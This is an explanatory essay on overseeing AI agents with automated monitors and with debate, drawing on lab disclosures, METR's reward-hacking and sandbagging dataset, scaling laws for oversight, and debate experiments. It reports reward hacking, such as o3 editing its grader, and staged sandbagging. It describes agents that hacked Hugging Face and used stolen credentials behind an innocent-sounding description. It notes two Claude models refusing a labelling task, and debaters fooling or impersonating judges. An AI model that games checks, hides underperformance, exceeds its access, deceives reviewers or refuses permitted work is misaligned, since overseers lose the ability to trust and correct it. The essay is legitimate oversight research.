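Frontier models already help develop their successors, as Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

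This is encouraging for bootstrapping, since a weaker model did much of the repair work on a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only failures that people had already identified. The early version had also received some training on alignment-related data before Sonnet 5 began.

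## A partner that reviews work and actions

Training can only correct failures that somebody has thought to look for. A checker runs after training, while the agent is doing real work, so it may also catch failures that nobody expected.

### From critics to auditors

Early checkers looked at finished work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model based on GPT-4 to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into pieces of this code and wrote the comments a reviewer who found them would make, so the researchers had examples in which they knew where the bug was. They then trained the critic with a reward model based on raters' choices between criticisms.

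On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the critic's comments to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also caught more bugs than the paid reviewers, but it reported some that didn't exist. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

An AI agent that works for several hours leaves much more to read, because it produces a transcript of its commands, their results and often its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. To check a transcript, developers usually prompt a general-purpose model with a description of the misbehaviour to look for, and the model returns a score for how suspicious the run seems. The checker's operator sets a threshold, and any run that scores above it goes to a person or triggers a block.

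The chain of thought is valuable evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that checkers that saw it outperformed those that saw only actions, and that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor, though frontier models are not perfectly monitorable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, warns that developers could lose this evidence if they change how they build their models.

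A checker may also need to read the whole run, because a sequence of steps can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. Suppose the hospital's agent cancels the maintenance contract for make B in March to save money. In June it recommends make A, on the grounds that nobody maintains make B. A checker that reads only the June recommendation will find the argument reasonable.

### What the laboratories disclose

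AI companies already use automated checkers to review their own coding agents. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, OpenAI uses a frontier reasoning model to check about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with reviews arriving about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week from a layered automated pipeline. Both companies review a session after it has finished, so a warning may come after a colleague has merged the code.

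The coverage figure is impressive, but a checker can read everything and still miss many problems. If people read thirty summaries a week, they depend on the automated layers to select the right thirty.

How much the delay matters depends on the job. If the hospital's agent places an order every minute, it will have placed about 30 more by the time the checker flags the first. This hardly matters if the supplier ships the next morning, but it could matter a great deal if the agent is changing the settings on pumps already attached to patients. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) says people have lost control when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm, so a correct flag that comes too late doesn't count as control.

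Carlucci and colleagues applied safety methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to an imaginary AI developer based on public documents. Their findings are about what companies publish, and a company may have better arrangements that it keeps private. Still, several of the problems they describe would arise in any organisation. When a company switches to a new model, the checker keeps applying rules based on the old model's behaviour until someone updates them. Human reviewers receive the agent's explanation along with its code, and tend to accept the explanation. Staff also remove rules that have never caught a real problem, which is sensible each time but gradually weakens the protection.

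OpenAI has since added a checker that reads the model's whole run as it develops and can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of internal cases in which a long-running model had taken unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. However, OpenAI gives no catch rate, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less often.

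### How much the best checkers catch

Researchers need runs for which they already know the right answer to measure a checker. METR (2025), a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, published such a dataset, MALT. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and found 1,014 to be benign. The other 1,676 each contained at least one behaviour that could spoil an evaluation.

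Most of these behaviours relate to reward hacking or sandbagging. In one case of reward hacking, METR asked a model to make a training program run faster, and the model skipped the training and handed in the reference model it had started with. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming or sabotaging a task, which a model might do to appear less capable than it is.

METR then prompted various models to act as checkers. The best one had an AUROC of 0.96 for detecting reward hacking, which means it would rate a randomly chosen bad run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one 96% of the time. The best score for detecting sandbagging was 0.91. With the threshold set to flag 5% of benign runs, the best checkers caught 80% to 90% of the bad ones.

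Access to the chain of thought helped a lot in detecting sandbagging but little in detecting reward hacking. METR suspects this is because a cheat has to appear in the agent's code or other output, whereas deliberate underperformance often doesn't. An intentionally weak attempt looks much like an honest failure unless the model has written down what it was doing.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated these tests a year later. They used two of METR's original checkers, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% false-positive rate, the best checkers caught nearly all reward hacking and around 80% of sandbagging. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 model had edited the function that graded its work so that the work would always pass. Every checker agreed with the human reviewers that this was reward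 hacking.

Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. They suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A hospital would want to find out about such refusals before relying on either model.

The sandbagging figure is less reliable than the one for reward hacking. METR searched its records for natural sandbagging and found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught, and had a second model remove references to the instruction from the reasoning. METR warns that these cases are often obvious, and that some kinds of sandbagging may leave no evidence in a transcript. The checkers caught around 80% of these staged cases, but the share of real ones they would catch is unknown. MALT does contain 103 natural cases of reward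 hacking, although METR says that the dataset's natural examples lack variety. METR regards success on the dataset as neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks.

### Why most flags can be false

A checker with a 5% false-positive rate can raise far more false flags than true ones, because in ordinary use nearly all runs are good. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs, of which 1,000 are bad, and its checker catches 98% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The checker raises 980 true flags and 49,950 false ones, so only about 2% of its flags are true.

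At ten minutes per flag, a person would need almost 8,500 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, to examine them all. That review would still miss the twenty bad runs that weren't flagged.

The problem is easy to overlook in a test, because researchers fill their datasets with bad runs. If the same checker read METR's 2,690 reviewed transcripts, it would raise about 1,642 true flags and 51 false ones, so 97% of its flags would be real. The general formula is:

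share of flags that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the base rate (the share of runs that are bad), s is the catch rate, and f is the false-positive rate. When p is very small, f matters much more than s. Catching all 1,000 bad runs in the million would add only 20 true flags, and about 2% of flags would still be real. If the false-positive rate fell to 0.1% instead, the checker would raise 999 false flags, and about half of its flags would be real.

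A stricter threshold lowers the false-positive rate, but it also lets more bad runs through. METR concludes that its checkers are useful where people have time to examine some false alarms, but need significant improvement where people can accept only very few. Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every problem, the more false alarms they got. They consider the models they tested extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not feasible for jobs where catching nearly every bad run is very important.

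That second use works because false alarms can be subtracted. If 5.093% of runs get flagged, as in the example, the company can estimate the base rate as:

p = (0.05093 − f) / (s − f)

With f at 5% and s at 98%, this gives the correct base rate of 0.1%. But if the company believes f is 4.9%, it will estimate the base rate at 0.2%, twice the true figure. When 10% of runs are bad, the same mistake only shifts the estimate from 10% to 10.1%. Hall and Thompson's advice is therefore sound for common misbehaviour, but for rare misbehaviour the company would have to know its checker's false-positive rate very precisely.

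A second checker could reread the flagged runs. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would leave 960 true flags and about 2,500 false ones, so 28% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two similar models will probably wrongly flag many of the same innocent runs, so the improvement would be smaller.

How much this matters depends on what happens after a false alarm. The hospital can put up with many false alarms if a flag only means that the head of purchasing glances at an order before it goes out, but not if each flag starts an investigation of the agent.

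### METR's reliance on AI reviewers

METR later had to depend on AI checkers itself, with no known correct answers to compare their findings against. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used.

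Three people couldn't read all this in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed large groups of sub-agents. The work used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages.

The investigators also had to check those pages. They tried to verify samples, but short extracts made little sense without context, and the agents' reports were hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One analysis agent left a lot of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two datasets. A search for records that agents had tampered with found 96 instances but missed several others.

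GPT-5.6 Sol also often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private code, with a description that made the change sound innocent. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked another analysis agent to look again, it replied that the first analysis agent might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

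METR found no evidence that either reviewer had misled it on purpose. A reviewer can become too sympathetic just by reading a long, one-sided account. The hospital's checker would run the same risk if it read 40 pages of the agent explaining why make A met every requirement.

But METR couldn't rule out deliberate deception either. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the reviewer, so it may also have favoured transcripts from its own copies. The investigators saw no specific case of lying, but they aren't confident they would have spotted one.

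They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Better prompts helped somewhat. But a manual investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had, so the realistic alternative to flawed AI review was to leave most of the evidence unread.

### Clever enough to understand, limited enough to trust

METR's difficulty is an example of a general dilemma, in which it seems a checker can't be both capable enough to do the job and limited enough to be safe. If the hospital's checker knows far less than the agent about pumps and supply contracts, it will approve orders that it doesn't understand. The hospital could replace it with a checker as capable as the agent, but developers would have trained that checker in much the same way, so the hospital would have no better reason to trust its values than the agent's.

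One of the argument's two assumptions is that models become harder to trust as they become more capable. This is plausible because people can test a weaker model more thoroughly, and it is less likely to keep up a deception without slipping. But a weak checker can still have bad values. It might undervalue alarms as badly as the agent does, and its weakness would only make it less able to scheme.

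The other assumption is that a checker needs about as much skill to understand the work as the agent needed to do it. This can be partly tested by measurement.

### How success falls with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between a checker and an opponent that tries to defeat it. They had many pairs of models play each other. From the results, they gave each model two Elo ratings, like those of chess players, one for its skill as a checker and one for its skill as an opponent. The chance that the checker wins is:

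1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

G is the checker's rating and H is the opponent's. Equal ratings give the checker a 50% chance. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the checker's chance falls to about 9%.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. In their theory, skill at a particular game is flat until a model has the minimum ability to play at all. It then rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as anyone can, and is flat again after that. On the rising part:

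E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

E(g) is the game rating of a model with general ability g. E₁ is the rating of a model that can't really play, g₁ is the minimum ability, and α is the slope. If α is larger for checkers than for opponents, the same increase in general ability raises a checker's rating more than its opponent's.

Engels and colleagues used four games. The last column of the table gives their estimate of how often oversight succeeds when the overseen system is 400 points ahead of the first checker in general ability.

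| Game | The checker's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | Both sides improved, checkers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improved on most question sets, debaters stayed level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour concealed in a program | Both sides improved, opponents faster | 10.0% |
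| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Checkers improved, opponents stayed roughly level | 9.4% |

These estimates already allow for bootstrapping from one system to a slightly stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose that checkers and opponents improve at the same rate, and that checkers have a 400-point advantage in the game when both sides have equal general ability. A checker then has a 50% chance of success against a system 400 points more capable. With one intermediate system, each of the two steps has a 76% chance, which makes 58% overall. With three, the overall chance falls to 52%, because there are more steps that can fail.

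If the game gives checkers no advantage at the start, adding intermediate systems lowers the success rate, from 9% with a single step to less than 6% with two. Bootstrapping therefore depends on finding tasks in which checkers already have an advantage.

The percentages in the table are projections from fitted lines, and the checkers did better in some of the actual games. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest checkers. Stronger opponents won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they were better at concealing working ones. In Wargames, another model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, and playing an escaping AI is very different from escaping. The measure of general ability is also rough, since votes on Chatbot Arena partly reflect which style of answer people like.

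The same gap in ability does far more damage in some tasks than in others. This finding is more useful than the nine-in-ten failure rate, which a hospital shouldn't assume applies to its own checker. Engels and colleagues recommend tasks that favour the checker from the start and in which greater ability helps checkers more than it helps their opponents.

### Checking can be easier than producing

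Some tasks are easier to check than to do. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but only a moment to confirm that 83 and 97 do. Similarly, a checker can notice that an order for make A has no alarm test attached without being able to negotiate with suppliers. The critic that McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained is evidence for this reply, since it was a GPT-4 model and found errors in the work of ChatGPT, a system of about the same ability.

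The reply is stronger when the checker rejects work than when it approves it. One missing alarm test is enough to reject an order, and anyone can confirm that the test is missing once the checker has pointed it out. To approve the order, the checker has to be satisfied that nothing important is wrong, including problems it may not have thought of. METR's investigators had the same difficulty with their thousand pages of analysis, where they could confirm an error once they had found it but had no easy way to establish that the rest was correct.

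The hospital could shift some of this burden to the agent by requiring it to submit the alarm records and a short comparison of the two makes with every order. It could also tell the checker to reject anything it can't follow. A weaker checker would then be less likely to approve an order it had misunderstood, but it would also reject more good orders.

### A checker without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would avoid the dilemma by using a different kind of system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would be non-agentic, meaning that it would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain what the system had observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Used as a checker, the system would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed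 action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability exceeded a limit that people had set.

Suppose the hospital asks how likely a patient is to be harmed in the next year because an alarm on make A fails. The system considers two explanations for the past failures. It assigns a 70% probability to a single faulty batch, in which case the risk of harm is 0.1%, and a 30% probability to a design flaw, in which case the risk is 2%. The combined risk is 0.67%. If the hospital's limit is 0.5%, the system blocks the order. A checker that used only the more likely explanation would have reported a risk of 0.1% and let the order through.

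If such a system worked, it could understand a great deal and still have no motive to mislead anyone. The hospital could then make the system as capable as it liked, which the dilemma rules out. But the 2025 paper is a research plan, and nobody yet knows whether developers can train a very capable system without giving it any goals. The checkers in METR's work and in Hall and Thompson's were ordinary general-purpose models, so their results don't indicate how well a Scientist AI would perform.

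People would still have to decide what counts as harm and where to set the limit. If they ask only about alarms, the system won't mention that make A is too heavy for the nurses to lift. False alarms are a problem here too, because a low limit will block many harmless orders.

### After the flag

Suppose the checker is good and flags the agent's fifth bad pump order in a month. The hospital cancels the order and no patient is harmed, but the agent still prefers cheap pumps.

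OpenAI's response when people noticed unwanted behaviour in its long-running model is a favourable example of what can follow detection. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and looked for causes. One cause was that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. OpenAI trained the model to remember them better and reports that the model then stayed aligned through longer runs. The company added the new checker and restored limited access. Detection was valuable here largely because it led to a cause that the developers knew how to address.

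Often nobody knows what caused the behaviour. METR's investigators could describe in detail what the agents had done to Hugging Face, but their agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and how OpenAI might correct it. The hospital could retrain its agent on the flagged orders, but the agent might learn only which orders the checker notices.

Without a repair, the hospital can take the agent off pump orders, return to an older model, or have its own staff do the purchasing again. Each option has drawbacks, and somebody needs the authority to insist on one. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI developers' published documents name someone who can widen a model's use before an audit is complete, but nobody with the matching power to narrow it. Companies may have given someone that power without saying so. If the hospital hasn't given anyone that power, the flags will go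 to people who can cancel a single order but can't withdraw the agent.

The hospital might also keep the agent and rely on the checker. If the agent attempts 1,000 bad orders a year and the checker stops 98% of them, 20 will go through every year, and the hospital will have to keep paying for the checker and for the people who read its flags.

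## Two systems that argue before a judge

The people who receive a checker's verdict may be unable to tell whether it is right. In a debate, the head of purchasing would hear the agent and its partner answer each other before she decided.

### The rules of the game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to judge directly. Two systems, which may be copies of one model, receive a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

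The reward is zero-sum, so one system gains exactly what the other loses. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both systems whenever both were honest. But nobody has a definition of honesty, fixed in advance, that would determine whether they were, so the two could earn the reward by telling lies that support each other. Whether a zero-sum reward is enough to prevent such cooperation is a separate question.

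Unlike a barrister, a debater chooses its own position, and both debaters may give the same answer. If honesty is the winning strategy, training should make the opening answers honest. The developers can then skip the debate and use the first answer.

This method rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test in each setting. They illustrate it with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing every fact about the two places. Each chooses the most damaging reply, until one of them has no good reply left.

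### How a short debate can settle a long question

The same narrowing works on questions with too many parts for a judge to check. *AI safety via debate* gives counting primes as an example. Primes are whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves, and there are 25 of them up to 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26, and the judge can add and has time to test one number but not all hundred.

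Bob disputes the claim, so Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to 26, so at least one of them is false. Bob points to a false one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 up to 50, 11 above |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 up to 75, 5 above |
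| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 2 up to 88, 3 above |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 | 1 up to 94, 2 above |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 | 1 up to 97, 1 above |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 98, 1 above |
| 99–100 | 1 | 0 | 99 is prime, 100 is not |

The judge now tests 99, finds that it is 9 times 11, and rules for Bob. Alice kept up the lie through seven splits, but each one left her a smaller range in which to hide it. A range of a million numbers would need only about 20 splits.

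Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much computing different questions need, to explain how far this could go. The theory treats work as manageable if it grows polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ, which grows exponentially, has 31 digits.

The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. For the class NP, the computer only has to check a "yes" in polynomial time after someone has supplied the right evidence, much as anyone can check the two factors of 8,051. A judge who works alone corresponds to P, and a judge who hears evidence from one system corresponds to NP. With an opponent, Alice can win a debate of two statements if:

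∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, x is Alice's statement, y is Bob's reply, and H is the judge's procedure, which gives 1 when the judge sides with Alice. The formula means that for some x, H gives 1 whatever y Bob chooses. A longer debate adds more alternating ∃s and ∀s. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. Most computer scientists believe this class is far larger than NP.

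According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play gives the right answer. Similarly, a novice watching two experts play Go can't assess the moves but can count the score at the end.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since it replaces the human judge with a flawless program and gives the debaters unlimited computing power. The assumption of unlimited computing power matters even in the prime example. Bob could point to a false half only because he knew the true counts, and he couldn't work those out for numbers hundreds of digits long.

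### An error that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe running the game with human debaters and judges. They kept changing the rules as dishonest debaters found ways around them. Some used an ambiguous phrase and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can then question the copy, which has no access to the later argument.

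The probabilities debaters gave their claims also caused a problem. If an honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest one gives it 99.99%, a judge who rewards whoever was closer to the outcome will favour the dishonest one 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano fixed this by scoring the probabilities in a way that heavily penalises overconfidence when the claim turns out false.

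They had no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, a few bad steps lead to a false conclusion. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are bad.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. Mathematicians can prove that it has prime factors smaller than itself without finding those factors. A dishonest debater who denies this can pick a number X and claim that there is no such factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could use that ability to factor RSA-2048, which nobody has done. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool anyone, because the honest side could explain why finding the factors is much harder than proving they exist. They found the pattern harder to spot in the physics problems they studied,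 such as one about an iceberg.

At the hospital, the agent might argue in 200 steps, one of them false, that pumps of make A are safe. The partner has seen enough pump records to know the conclusion is wrong, but it can't find the false step. If the head of purchasing checks ten steps at random, she has a 5% chance of finding it. Otherwise, all ten steps she checks are sound, while the partner still insists that there is an error somewhere.

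The judge can't solve this by siding with the partner whenever an argument is long, because honest arguments can also be long, and a single error could ruin many of them. A dishonest partner could then defeat every such argument by saying that something must be wrong. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge hears one side say that an error is unlikely and the other say that it is likely, and neither side can point to one.

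Such arguments are fairly easy to build. The debater starts from an answer and picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but would have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater then argues that the claim supports the answer, and defends the claim itself in the same way. After ten rounds, a debater with a false answer has made about five false claims, all of which sound like things an honest debater would say.

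Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a search to find any flaw, or robust enough that overturning it would take many flaws. In complexity-theory terms, debaters limited to polynomial time can settle only problems in MA, a version of NP in which the checker can make random choices, and not all those in PSPACE.

Experts know a lot that they can't break down into steps a judge can verify. A nurse who has spent a thousand shifts with similar pumps may be right to distrust a particular one, but be unable to justify this in steps that a purchasing manager can verify. An AI system may know things in the same way, in which case its honest answer could lose to a well-argued false one.

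### What the theorems assume

Two later papers try to prove that honesty can win even when the debaters have limited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) look for debate rules under which the honest side needs only limited computing power and the judge needs less. They treat each question as a zero-sum game in which the debaters may use any program. Where such rules exist, the side arguing for the correct answer has a strategy that stays within a fixed computing limit and gives it the larger expected reward, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

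Such a guarantee would justify training by self-play, in which a model debates copies of itself. But it assumes that the honest side can write out its reasoning in a form that the judge can check step by step. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, that form can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own route to the answer is short. The debaters would then have to break the problem into parts and examine only some of them, which makes obfuscated arguments possible.

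The same three researchers addressed that case in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to name the false one. Alice then chooses a claim whose probability she thinks he got wrong, and the debate continues on that claim.

Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among 100, and nobody, including her, can tell which it is. Bob can then give each claim a 99% probability of being true. Alice has little to gain by picking any one of them, because 99% is about right for a claim chosen blindly. But Bob's estimates together imply that about one claim in the set is false, which is enough to cast doubt on her conclusion.

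An honest Alice can also run into difficulty. Suppose all 100 of her claims are true and her conclusion needs every one. If Bob again gives each claim 99% and treats them as independent, he calculates only a 37% chance that they all hold. The theorem therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the probability of the main one. A true answer supported only by fragile arguments may still lose, so the new rules do more to stop false claims from winning than to ensure that true ones do.

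In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) list two further assumptions. The claim must break down within a manageable number of levels into pieces that a reliable verifier can check, and the estimator must play its best response to the prover. They tried to train models to play this way on reading-comprehension questions, but the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful.

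Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can learn, and say the model's size doesn't fully explain it. But they used a model with about a billion weights for both roles, and before training it sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Their result is a warning about very small models and doesn't show how larger ones would perform.

In theory, too, good incentives don't guarantee successful learning. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) considers a Proposer, who gives answers, and a Responder, who objects to them. If each trains to lose as few rounds as possible in the worst case, the Responder has no reason to learn a good strategy, because its worst case is a Proposer who is always right, against whom every strategy does equally badly. Training to minimise regret, the gap between a player's result and the best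 it could have achieved, avoids this problem. In the paper's example, debate makes many mistakes under the first objective and few under the second.

### How judges have fared

The first experiment in *AI safety via debate* used pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole picture, while the judge, a small image-recognition program, saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with debate, when the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. When the liar could instead adapt its answer to the pixels already revealed, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time.

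In the digit experiment, though, the debaters could only reveal true pixels, and the judge was a program with no prior beliefs about the digits. Irving and colleagues worried that people might judge arguments by what they already believed, or lose track of a long debate even if they could follow each step. Later researchers tested debate with language models, usually comparing it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time.

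In 2024, Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate helped both human and AI judges. The same year, Kenton and colleagues also tried tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly on those tasks. So part of debate's early success may have come from debaters quoting useful passages, which helps less if the judge already has the text but can't understand it.

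Consultancy was also a weak baseline for judging debate. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a speaker recalls an AI judge that believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time. If the adviser is right half the time and the judge trusts it equally whether it is right or wrong, the judge will also be right only half the time. A follow-up by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used a better-calibrated judge. Training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training advisers to persuade brought no such gain.

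Some of the better results for debate since then have come from studies with human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19, a subject many of them already had firm views on. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after they heard from a single adviser.

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had three turns each, of up to 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas accuracy in the group that heard a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

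These judges started below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the subject. Forgetting that belief and guessing would have produced more than half of the gain. Accuracy after the debate was 57.6%, so over four in ten judges ended with the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, with accuracy rising from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test found no significant difference.

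Some of the AI judges did worse after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, while GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Carro and colleagues found no gain comparable to that of human judges in most of their tests with AI judges.

In panels of judges, a weighted vote raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges reliably improved their accuracy. When similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. This happened even when the judges who were right reported more confidence. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern.

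*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, one model proposes an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge rules on whether it is correct. The paper tests five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. It scores them by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

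Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings and made no real difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

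When debate did help, it was mainly because the judge stopped approving wrong answers. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. For the hospital, one good objection from the partner may therefore help as much as a full debate, provided that the head of purchasing looks up the alarm records herself. But these critics were free to agree, so the result is weaker evidence of how a judge copes with an opponent that tries to mislead it.

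### Training on the judge's verdicts

Most of these experiments used debate to help a judge at the time of the decision, but Irving and colleagues had proposed it for training. The strongest evidence on debate as a training method comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play two roles on competition-style mathematics problems. It wrote solutions as Alice and criticised them as Bob. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest.

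They also trained Alice without a critic. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, a common result of training too hard against an imperfect score. She had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete.

With Bob present, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him. Training against the actual answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The larger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers who lack an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they need a method that remains safe when they train for too long.

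In early trials without a word limit, Bob, the critic, wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left Bob less room to explain a subtle error.

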